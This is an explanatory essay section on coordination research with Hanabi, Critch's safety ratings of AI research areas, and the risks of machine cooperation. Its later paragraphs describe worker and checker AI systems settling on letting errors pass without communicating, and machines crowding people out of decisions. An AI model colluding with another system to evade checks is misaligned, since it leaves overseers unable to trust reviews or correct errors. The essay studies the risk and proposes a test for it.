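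Hanabi also can't reveal a mistaken objective, since the score is correct by definition. Two kitchen robots told to clear the table quickly might cooperate flawlessly and take plates from people who are still eating. Better teamwork would make the problem worse. If the diners disagree about whether the meal is over, the robots also need a way to decide whose wishes count. Dafoe and colleagues mostly leave the problem of giving machines the right goals to alignment research, and take each agent's basic preferences as given.

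Some ideas from zero-shot coordination may still help where goals differ. Two parties can both prefer a deal to no deal but clash over how to divide a resource. Hammond and colleagues cite Other-Play alongside older work in game theory that tries to choose among possible deals by respecting symmetries. If nothing distinguishes the two parties, an equal split is a natural choice. Symmetry doesn't settle what they should do when one needs the resource more, or lies about needing it.

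### Does this research reduce the gravest risks?

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten research areas on how much they help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, the field behind most of the methods tested in Hanabi, got 2 out of 10. Interpretability research got 8. Critch called the scores entirely subjective, and they rate whole fields rather than particular projects.

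He expected most of the existential risk from AI to come from the complicated behaviour of many interacting systems, but he objected that companies would mainly use this research to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, which might endanger society. He saw the most promise in getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive tasks, because this could prevent destructive conflicts. Hanabi agents often train separately, but they have nothing to compete over.

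Critch gave the field a higher score, 6 out of 10, for teaching researchers how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well. Hanabi does well by that standard because a card game and two separate training runs are enough to show that agents can be excellent with one partner and useless with another. Critch also gave human-robot interaction 6 out of 10 for its direct help with safety, partly because it makes researchers think about real people. By the same reasoning, Hanabi studies with human partners should be worth more than another small gain in cross-play.

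His low opinion of some technical work depends on how companies decide when to release a product. If they wait until it reaches a fixed level of reliability, research that makes agents more reliable with strangers only makes the release earlier. Commenters on his post replied that companies also weigh other qualities, such as speed. In that case, better methods could make the product safer as well as earlier. Since coordination failures are bad for business, companies may well pay for much of this research themselves. A safety funder might do better to support independent tests, because companies have less reason to publish bad results.

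Another reply was that experiments with today's agents could reveal a harmful way of coordinating early enough for regulators to act. This is a better argument for studying how conventions form than for training agents to coordinate more smoothly. The two kinds of work can overlap, because researchers often have to build a better method to find out why the old one failed.

The people who make the case for cooperation research have a stake in it. Edward Hughes, a co-author of the 2019 Hanabi proposal, helped write both *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and Foerster helped write the second. But both papers also discuss how cooperation between machines could be harmful.

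### When better coordination is the danger

Critch worried that machines might become so good at cooperating with each other that they gradually pushed people out of decisions, and perhaps replaced them entirely. Milder forms of unwanted cooperation already exist. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that this raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The algorithms adapted to market conditions over time, so this isn't evidence that algorithms can collude the first time they interact.

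Unwanted cooperation could also undermine supervision. Some proposals for safe AI use one system to check another's work or look for its weaknesses, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these may fail if the systems learn to collude. Both systems might recognise that the checker could let a mistake pass, and settle on that without exchanging a message. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, programs written by different language models usually chose the same arbitrary code without any contact. That was harmless, but the ability to find a common plan independently could also help a worker and its checker collude.

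Dafoe and colleagues accept that skills for cooperation can also help agents collude, deceive or make threats, but they propose that large, widely shared improvements in these skills usually do more good than harm. They reason that cooperation directly benefits those who take part, while improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They also argue that larger cooperative groups have generally been more effective than smaller, rivalrous ones in both biological evolution and human history.

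This defence depends on the improvements being widely shared. Critch feared a future in which machines get much better at working together and people don't, so those who lose out have no gain to offset their losses. An agent that coordinates well only with other agents would add to that imbalance, while one that people can understand and work with might reduce it. The choice of training and testing partners therefore affects who benefits from the research.

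Developers could test for unwanted coordination by giving a worker and a checker, who can't communicate, a task in which both score more if the checker overlooks a planted error. They could then compare checkers that are copies of the worker, checkers from the same company and checkers from other companies. A high cross-play score would be worrying because it would suggest that different models can coordinate to let errors through.
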